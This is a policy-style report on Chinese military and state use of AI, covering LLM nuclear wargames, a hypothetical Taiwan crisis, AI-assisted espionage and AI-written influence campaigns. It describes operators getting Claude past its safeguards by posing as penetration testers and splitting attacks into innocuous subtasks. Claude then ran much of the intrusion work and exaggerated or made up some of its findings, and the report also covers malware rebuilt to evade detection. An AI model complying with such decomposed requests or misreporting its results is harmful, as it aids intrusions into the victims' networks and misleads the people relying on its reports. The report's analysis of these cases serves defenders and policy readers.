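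People make the same mistake without AI. In 1983, Soviet commanders raised the readiness of nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise. Forecasting software is therefore best compared with the officers who would otherwise judge the signal, but nobody outside the PLA can test its systems that way. Researchers have instead tested commercial language models as leaders or advisers in simulated crises.

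In an early experiment, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use. A more recent test, in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), produced even more escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced a move and then secretly chose one, which could be different. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concession options.

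Time pressure had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some of Payne's scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Payne's program also caused accidents by replacing some moves with more aggressive ones. It told only the player whose move had changed, so the opponent couldn't know the move was unintended. In two of the three all-out nuclear wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme but lesser step, and an accident turned it into all-out war. The models also misread restraint, though as weakness rather than as preparation for an attack. In one game, Claude was winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

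Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and ran every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). Every model chose actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers.

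The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games, and the two players together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would still have included it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's players had territory to win and an opponent that fought back, while the models in the benchmark answered a single multiple-choice question.

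For a military staff, the models' inconsistency may matter more than their average aggression. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek, which the PLA has repeatedly asked for, was the least consistent. On 42 per cent of prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may be sensible because their nuclear doctrines differ.

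Neither study compared the models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American MBA students in four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. Depending on the model, its choice of action matched the students' in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The students' choices also became more severe from one round to the next, so escalation in simulations is not unique to AI. However, students are a weak substitute for military officers.

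These rates do not estimate how a real crisis would go. Real military staff can hear objections from colleagues, draw on several intelligence sources and often wait. The benchmark left out choices such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Its prompts were in English, and language can change the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept the history of a crisis fixed and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. PLA officers would presumably work in Chinese, with their own data and instructions.

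In 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But an AI model can still influence that decision, for example by writing the summary a leader reads before making it.

### An ambiguous naval movement

Suppose China is holding a large exercise around Taiwan, and the US president orders an aircraft carrier and its escorts to move several hundred miles east to calm the situation. The ships switch off their position signals as a precaution. The State Department advises Americans to leave Taiwan.

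In one possible Taiwan crisis, PLA software detects the U.S. Navy moving valuable ships out of missile range, limiting its radio and radar emissions, and evacuating civilians. The software has been trained to associate these signs with preparations for a strike, so it rates an American attack as likely. The PLA sends its missile submarines to sea so that a first strike can't destroy them in port. American software matches the departures to preparations for nuclear war and recommends that attack submarines follow. When China's seabed sensors detect one of the attack submarines, PLA commanders have what looks like proof that the Americans were targeting their nuclear weapons all along.

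Both systems have identified the movements correctly but got the reasons for them wrong. Suppose one such withdrawal in 100 comes before an attack, and the Chinese software flags 90 per cent of the withdrawals that do and 10 per cent of those that don't. Only about 8 per cent of its warnings would then be right. Such crises are too rare for anyone to know the true rates, so officers can't check whether the software's confidence is justified. If they had time, they could still call the other side or ask what else would explain the movement.

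Better information could also calm the crisis. If Chinese satellites showed that American bombers, tanker aircraft and ammunition ships had stayed where they were, the carrier's withdrawal would look much less threatening. The engineer David Stupples argues that an ocean made transparent by AI could reduce the incentive for a surprise attack, though he thinks it could also start a race to preserve secrecy. The argument that better information calms a crisis is strongest for preparations too big to hide, such as loading an invasion fleet, and weaker for missile submarines, which a country can attack once it can see them.

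### Would an attack on Taiwan look easier to win?

The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on China's military, released on 23 December 2025, warned that China was preparing to "fight and win a war on Taiwan by the end of 2027", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*. Breaking Defense (2025) describes this as Xi's directive that the PLA be able to win if he orders an attack, so it is a readiness goal and does not show that he has decided to attack. The Pentagon sees continued progress towards the goal despite the purges, according to Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026).

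AI could affect Xi's decision about Taiwan even if it worked badly. Seif warns that any "perceived erosion" of America's freedom to operate underwater could embolden China. PLA Daily has complained that units falsify exercise data and that models give results that commanders want. If so, simulations could make an invasion look easier than it would be. Accurate software might have the opposite effect by showing leaders how many ships they would lose.

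Cheap drones and better sensors would probably help Taiwan most against a landing. Chinese ships would have to cross roughly 100 miles of open water, where they are far easier to find than submarines. Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that AI and modern guidance make accurate. With enough of these weapons, Taiwan could sink transport ships without a navy comparable to China's. But China could use its much larger drone output to exhaust Taiwan's air defences. Taiwan would also need most of its weapons in place before the fighting began, since an island under attack is hard to resupply.

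In a blockade, the same technology could favour China, because American and Taiwanese ships would have to come through waters China was watching. China has been testing two uncrewed submarines about 40 metres long, compared with 26 metres for the largest American design, the Orca. Vessels of that size could lay mines or carry torpedoes without putting a crew at risk. Horowitz cautions that it is unclear whether they perform as well as their published specifications suggest.

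He expects China's efforts to turn such technologies into military capabilities to take 10 to 15 years. China could well field them before the United States does, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. On that timetable, the undersea network would be of little use in a war in 2027 but much more useful in one in the late 2030s.

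## How much do Chinese state hackers gain from AI?

AI lets Chinese hackers attack more organisations at once and do the routine work of an intrusion faster. There is little public evidence that state hackers have used it to break into networks they could not have reached before. Outsiders know more about hackers' use of AI than about the PLA's command software, because victims, AI companies and security firms each see part of an attack.

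### Where AI saves time

Before breaking in, hackers study who works at the target, what software it runs and which outside firms have access. A language model can do much of this from public sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers who asked models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. This helps them send convincing emails to the right people.

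The hackers then need a way in, such as a stolen password or a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Older scanning tools are good at finding inputs that crash a program. Language models can also spot mistakes in a program's logic, such as an exception that lets a user skip a login check.

Once inside a network, spies explore it, copy files and work out which ones matter. Sorting stolen files used to require analysts who could read the victim's language, but a model can do it in hours. AI may also make stolen source code more useful. In 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, China-linked spies stole technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. A model that can read a whole code base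 would speed up that search.

People still make the main decisions in AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found that hackers of all kinds still chose their targets and reviewed the results themselves.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known Chinese case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful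 intrusions but did not name the victims.

The operators built a framework in which Claude split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to other copies of itself. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It kept notes throughout so that the operators could stop and resume or pass the work to colleagues. Most of the hacking tools were free and widely available, and the group itself built the software that connected them to Claude.

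People chose the targets and had the final say on whether to use a flaw, whether to go deeper with stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person took five to 20 minutes to check its findings and approve what to steal.

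Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of its requests. If people did only a tenth to a fifth of the work, one operator could in principle do the job of five to ten. The true gain was probably smaller. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its figure may leave out much of the work of planning the campaign and building the framework. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

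### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims. Its report contains no "indicators of compromise", the internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations could look for in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, one of these researchers, also said that existing defences would probably catch such common tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first described thousands of requests per second, to say there were thousands in total, often several per second.

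Anthropic says that it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. That may have helped the victims, but it does not let outsiders test the claims. The report also gives no reasons for blaming the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry repeated its usual denial and said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The independent critics made a similar complaint about what Anthropic had published.

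Anthropic's 2026 report partly answers the criticism. It lists indicators of compromise for several groups, including one that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. The report gives none for the Chinese-speaking group. The 2025 campaign very probably took place, but Anthropic is still the only source for the 80 to 90 per cent figure and the link to the Chinese state.

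### What has come to light since

AI companies' reports show Chinese groups handing more of their work to AI over time. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described two Chinese groups that used language models for routine tasks: translating documents, looking things up and fixing code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still concluded that hackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new kinds of attack from its models.

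In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a group that US prosecutors link to the Ministry of State Security, had used Google's Gemini model to plan tests for weaknesses in American organisations. Google's May report described a suspected China-linked hacker who had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents kept a record of what they found and chose their next tool themselves. Another Chinese group, APT27, used Gemini to help write software for managing a network of relays, which hide where an attack comes from.

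By September, China-linked hackers were running AI inside cloud systems they had already broken into, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026). The victim then pays for the computing power, and AI companies are less likely to notice. One Chinese group was also experimenting with automated exploitation, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

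Evidence from a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government is especially useful because it came from Dream, an Israeli security firm, rather than a company that sells AI models. Dream found about 1,400 of the attackers' files in an online archive. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers used open-source models and agent software to take more than 2,500 personnel records. The system searched for new techniques that suited its target and corrected some of its own mistakes. It then scanned a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Dream stressed that people had carefully adjusted the system for the task.

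Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack. The files suggest that the operator speaks Chinese, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has formally identified the attackers or their country, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The choice of target makes a Chinese state link plausible.

It is harder to tell whether the Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 report worked for the state. Its members probably lived in Changsha, in southern China, and two were undergraduates. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. It used 13 software agents to collect public material on a schedule, such as US military contract notices, and other software summarised this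 material in the style of an intelligence report.

Anthropic calls this espionage but does not name a state sponsor. It says the group's hands-on intrusions were "exclusively" against victims in China, which would be strange for Chinese state spies. It also says the group obtained citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but does not explain how the two statements fit together.

The flaws the group found may have been its most valuable output. One automated process examined network equipment around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and the group confirmed them in its own lab. Even if these students worked for themselves, the Chinese state could benefit. US prosecutors say I-Soon, the Shanghai contractor, sometimes broke into networks on its own initiative, then sold Chinese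 agencies what it had stolen.

### Crime and other countries' spies

Much of the recent growth in AI-assisted hacking has no known connection to China. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Its figures are not evidence about the Chinese state, since criminals everywhere can use the same tools.

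Russian-speaking hackers, not Chinese ones, ran the most automated attack that Google has described. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that their system succeeded on its own but left obvious traces. In Anthropic's report, a single French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics. The Russian group had agents that tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products could no longer detect it.

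China's state hackers already had skilled staff and money, so AI may help them less than it helps a lone activist with neither. As AI spreads hacking skills more widely, attacks also become harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat a large, technically skilled campaign as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic says that this method no longer works.

### When hackers can run the model themselves

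Hackers escape the monitoring that exposed GTG-1002 if they run an open-weight model privately, so it matters how good such models are at hacking. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), six to seven months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

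A six-month lag is large when abilities grow quickly. The research group Lyptus measured a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a model six to seven months behind the leader can complete tasks a little less than half as long.

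The gap also depends on the skill. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 against Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two models scored about the same at finding known flaws (84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Mythos 5), but GLM-5.3 was well behind at writing exploits (54.4 per cent against 78.0). In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

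Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai recognised the danger and at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Such limits stop working once the weights are public, because the developer can't take the model back. The model's refusals also offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given.

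So when an American company restricts a new hacking ability, it delays other people's access by roughly half a year, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from hostile users.

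For Chinese state hackers, the delay may be even shorter. They can try to trick a closed model, as GTG-1002 did, or use stolen access, which makes their activity look like a paying customer's. If they run an open model instead, outsiders may learn how they used it only if the hackers make a mistake. Dream found out this way when the Taiwan attackers left their files online.

### What the PLA has asked for

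In its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, the PLA sought AI for attacking and defending computer networks. Probasco and colleagues found the requests "strikingly explicit" about sensitive abilities, and think the PLA was trying to reach commercial companies that do not usually work for it. The PLA also wanted software to recover deleted data from digital devices, which investigators could use in China as well as abroad.

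The requests do not connect the PLA to any known intrusion. They date from before agents could carry out most of an attack, so they may understate what the PLA wants now. The July 2026 notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility suggests the PLA's interest has moved to language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "cyber special operations" by China's police, which are propaganda and harassment despite the name.

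### Attackers or defenders?

AI gives attackers the clearest advantage after a flaw is discovered but before users install the fix. Developers of open-source software often publish the fix in their code before releasing the update, so anyone can study it to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, a trivial sum for an intelligence service. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

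Defenders have advantages too. They can search their own code before they release it, and they can use the best closed models openly. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects, and Google uses AI agents to find and repair flaws. But someone still has to check each repair and get it to users, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

Automated attacks are also easy to notice at present, which matters more to spies than to thieves. A criminal who steals a database in three hours may not care if the victim finds out the next day, but China's spies often want to stay in a network for years. US agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. An AI agent that makes thousands of requests could expose that kind of access, so state hackers may run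 their most valuable operations by hand and use AI for the rest.

AI probably helps attackers more for now against organisations that are slow to update their software, and defenders more where software makers can ship fixes within days. Britain's cyber agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw this autumn. Small organisations that used to be too much trouble to attack one by one, such as a ministry's suppliers or a local utility, may therefore be the most exposed to Chinese hacking.

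## How do covert Chinese influence campaigns use AI, and do they change opinions?

Covert Chinese influence campaigns use AI to study their targets, create fake identities, write and translate posts, and draft progress reports for superiors. AI has made the campaigns faster and cheaper to run. But most of the posts researchers have traced reached few real people, and there is no good public evidence that they changed many opinions. The best-documented harm is to Chinese dissidents abroad, whom the operators try to frighten or wear down.

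### From Spamouflage to language models

The best-known Chinese campaign is Spamouflage, also called Dragonbridge, which researchers have tracked since 2019. Its operators use fake or hijacked accounts to flood large and small platforms with identical videos, images and posts that favour Beijing. In 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, linked the campaign to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement".

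Spamouflage began using AI before language models were widely known. Its operators gave fake accounts computer-generated photographs of nonexistent people, which nobody can trace to a real person's profile. In 2023 they posted videos with AI-generated news anchors, almost certainly made with software from the British company Synthesia. Before the 2024 US election, they used the same AI-generated face for the profile picture of a supposed American on X and for the narrator of videos about US politics. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study by the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found such material easy to spot because the presenters' lips moved out of time with their words and the scripts were full of grammatical errors.

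In January 2023, a group from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would lead to more propagandists, larger campaigns and more persuasive messages that were harder to detect. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared this forecast with nine campaigns, four of them Chinese or pro-Chinese and most of the others Russian. The campaigns had become faster, cheaper and larger, but their quality was still low and few real users engaged with them.

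That study is a year old, and AI models now produce much better text and images, so clumsy grammar is no longer a reliable sign of a fake. Even with better content, the campaigns still struggle to reach people. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes a Spamouflage network on Facebook that had moved to more sophisticated AI images by April but still attracted little interest from the Tibetans it was trying to influence.

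### What AI does at each stage

Much of what outsiders know about the operators' daily work comes from OpenAI, which can read what its users type. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups of accounts that posted about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI closed all these accounts.

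A campaign starts by studying its targets. Language models suit this work because they can read thousands of posts in many languages and summarise what a person cares about. One of the tariff accounts asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but not on collecting it.

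The operators then need accounts that look like real people. The data-centre group posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. In a work report about Facebook, its members advised giving each account a believable everyday persona, starting it with a mix of lifestyle, current-affairs and professional posts, and creating backup accounts. An account with three months of posts about cooking looks more trustworthy than a new one that posts only about politics. People used to spend time writing those early posts, but AI can now produce them with little human effort.

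AI saves the most labour in writing and translating. The tariff group asked AI for large batches of short, colloquial comments, under a set length, in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Graphika found another network, very likely in China, that used AI to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN for 11 websites and 16 social media accounts. These hid where the articles came from, but some of the pictures still carried CGTN's logo.

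AI helps less with getting people to read the posts. The data-centre group asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to many accounts and manage their interactions automatically. But automated accounts without followers have no audience, and platforms look for this kind of coordinated behaviour.

Operators also use AI for office work. The February user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports for superiors. These reports gave OpenAI its best view of the campaign. They may also help explain why such campaigns continue despite small audiences, because a unit that has to account for its work can report how many posts it published, whether or not anyone read them.

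### "Cyber special operations"

The February user's name for this work was "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan had six parts:

- posting and spreading negative comments about her
- sending Japanese politicians complaints about her views on immigration from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
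- blaming her for the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- stirring up anger about US tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- praising living conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now under way without ChatGPT. The refusal seems to have hindered the operators very little.

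OpenAI could check part of this story, because the status report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Its investigators found the hashtag on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, often on newly created accounts and next to cartoons of Takaichi. Almost nobody had seen what they found. The most popular YouTube video had four views, the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108, and most posts on X had no reactions. These figures may leave out more successful posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days.

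The status reports also describe a much larger organisation. According to the user, 300 people in one province did this work, and other provinces had similar teams. They ran thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms and could choose from over 100 tactics. The province's teams had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines.

All these numbers come from one user, who was writing for superiors and had reason to make the operation look impressive. OpenAI could not confirm most of them. One figure is more believable because it is unflattering. Of the more than 50,000 posts the user's unit had published on Western platforms, fewer than 150, or less than 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

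OpenAI's evidence for a link to Spamouflage is fairly strong. The user called a website that the teams had built to publish dissidents' personal details the "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same unusual phrase appears in the logo of a site that OpenAI had connected to Spamouflage in 2024. OpenAI also found an X account that had attacked both Takaichi and a well-known Chinese dissident. But OpenAI did not name the user or the police agency, so outsiders cannot check the link to law enforcement.

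### Data centres and tariffs

The two campaigns in OpenAI's June report mainly targeted the United States. In the first, operators claimed that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. They attached AI-written comments and edited pictures to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI thinks the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

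The second campaign attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a discussion. The operators used vocabulary typical of China's police, but OpenAI could not determine which institution they belonged to. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

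OpenAI placed the tariff campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means that the posts stayed on one platform and nobody outside the operation picked them up. OpenAI did not categorise the data-centre campaign, but it found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

OpenAI needs new data centres, so it benefits if the public associates their critics with Beijing. But the company acknowledged that concern about energy prices is genuine and that the campaign does not appear to have shifted public opinion. The fact that a few Chinese accounts repeated an American complaint is not evidence that Americans got it from China.

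It is also odd that these operators used an American model to criticise American AI, when the February user had described teams that relied on Chinese models. OpenAI does not know why. It can only catch people who use its own products, so it may be seeing the less careful operators.

### GoLaxy's sales pitch and the PLA's requests

Leaked company files describe a far more ambitious effort by GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive at Vanderbilt University in the United States, Goldstein and Benson present GoLaxy as a state-aligned firm that collects data, builds "precision profiles" of people and spreads AI-written propaganda on a large scale.

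GoLaxy's system, as described in the files, would collect a person's public posts and estimate their views and concerns. A language model would then write a message to suit that person, a fake persona would deliver it, and the system would adjust the next message based on the response. Because each target would get a different argument, this would be much harder to recognise as a campaign than Spamouflage, which sends everyone the same video.

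The files include profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and of politicians in Taiwan. When The New York Times reported on them in August 2025, GoLaxy denied that it was building a bot network or psychological profiles. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials.

The profiles show an interest in these politicians, but they don't show that anyone used the profiles to influence them. A list of legislators with their views and committee seats could be just as useful to a lobbyist or an embassy. Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy "deploys" its propaganda, while Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, who discussed the same leak three months later, had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. Their caution is safer, since company documents like these describe both finished products and promised ones. Stronger evidence would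 be a group of fake accounts that matched GoLaxy's records, or a customer's report on what the system had achieved. Internal files from other Chinese firms, such as the censorship supplier Geedge Networks, have provided more proof that the firms' systems were used.

The PLA is a likely customer for such a system. Its officers write about "cognitive domain operations", efforts to shape what opponents perceive, believe and decide. In the requests for proposals that CSET studied, the PLA asked for deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) and for software to work out the political views of foreign populations. Together these would let it choose a message for a particular group and make it appear to come from someone that group trusts.

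The requests don't show that the PLA received or used these tools. Deepfakes might also matter more in a war than in peacetime politics, because they would only have to fool people for a few hours. In March 2022, hackers used a Ukrainian news site to post a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. A better fake, released while an attack on Taiwan had cut the island's communications, would be harder to answer.

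### Taiwan's elections of November 2026

Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026, in which voters chose mayors and county chiefs, were the most closely watched recent test of Chinese influence campaigns. The main target was the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing calls separatist. Several organisations reported campaigns before or soon after the vote, some with stronger reasons than others for blaming China.

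Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, counted more than 2.5 million "disputed or false" items from China in the first nine months of the year, up 48 per cent from 1.69 million a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). Nearly 70 per cent of them were on Facebook, and the share on Threads had doubled, the Taiwanese news site SETN reported. The bureau said that Chinese state media start a story, and then paid commenters and public relations firms spread it with fake accounts and AI-generated videos.

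The 2.5 million figure is hard to interpret. It counts items the bureau collected, so it can rise if China posts more or if the bureau searches harder. "Disputed" could cover opinions as well as falsehoods, and the bureau answers to a government led by the party under attack. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately comment, but Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwan's elections.

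Taiwanese officials gave more detail about nearly 2,700 Threads accounts that they reported to Meta. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that almost all the accounts were less than four months old. In a group of 2,400, 74 per cent gave China as their location, 1 per cent gave Russia and most of the rest gave none. They fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names but different numbers, which suggests that someone created them in batches. The officials concluded that operators in China or Russia had probably created the accounts to influence the elections.

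This is good evidence that the accounts were linked, but weaker evidence of who ran them or why. Commercial spammers also create accounts in batches, and an operator posing as Taiwanese would normally avoid showing a Chinese location.

Meta and the officials also disagree about what the accounts did. One official said that they posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in things like fortune-telling, then began to criticise the government and say they would not vote. SETN reported similar claims from security officials, who said that some users had posed as DPP supporters or shared political predictions from tarot cards. Meta removed the accounts, many of which it had already disabled, but said that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. Meta is in a better position to know because it can see every post and follower, but it has an interest in showing that its platform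 was under control. Meta and the officials could both be partly right if the officials were describing a smaller or different set of accounts.

The officials also told Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. These drew 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions, or about 1,100 per video, far more than the cartoons of Takaichi. Most of the videos attacked DPP politicians and policies. Some accused Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, of bullying as a student, which he denies. The published account does not explain how the officials tied the videos to China.

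Lin (2026), in *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts*, reported that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found 294 Threads accounts showing attractive women who supposedly wanted to marry Taiwanese men. NewsGuard linked the accounts to China because they resembled earlier Chinese campaigns. When it published its findings in June, NewsGuard expected the accounts to turn to politics later.

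In March, Meta reported disrupting a network whose payments left a clearer trail. Its members used internet addresses in Taiwan to look local but paid for about $15,000 of advertising partly in Chinese yuan and Hong Kong dollars, according to Tech Policy Press' *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing With AI*. People appear to have run this network by hand, which shows a covert campaign does not need AI.

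On 4 December, after the vote, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported research by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese organisation that studies Chinese propaganda. Posts from 100 of the accounts it identified had more than 25 million views, and most of the accounts criticised the DPP. If the accounts are linked to China, this campaign reached far more people than those OpenAI found. But CNA calls the link "suspected". Doublethink Lab also has a connection to the election, because Puma Shen used to chair it.

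The DPP did fairly well despite all this. Wu (2026), in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*, reported that the party won ten of the 22 cities and counties, up from five in 2022, but lost the Taipei race. With almost 90 per cent of Taipei's polling stations counted, Shen had 45.6 per cent of the vote to the incumbent's 53.8. The party was also on course to win the most votes across the island for the first time since 2014, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026).

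The result rules out a large, decisive Chinese success, but not a smaller effect, because nobody knows how the DPP would have done without the campaigns. Local issues such as welfare mattered more to voters than China did. Beijing had also sanctioned Shen and put him under investigation, and this open pressure may also have won the party some sympathy.

### Do views change minds?

A view is counted when a post appears on a screen, even if the reader scrolls past it, disagrees with it or already holds the same opinion. One person can account for many views, and automated accounts can add more. Shadow Play, a pro-Chinese network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI-generated voices, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that some of its videos had no comments, and that many comments on others probably came from fake accounts.

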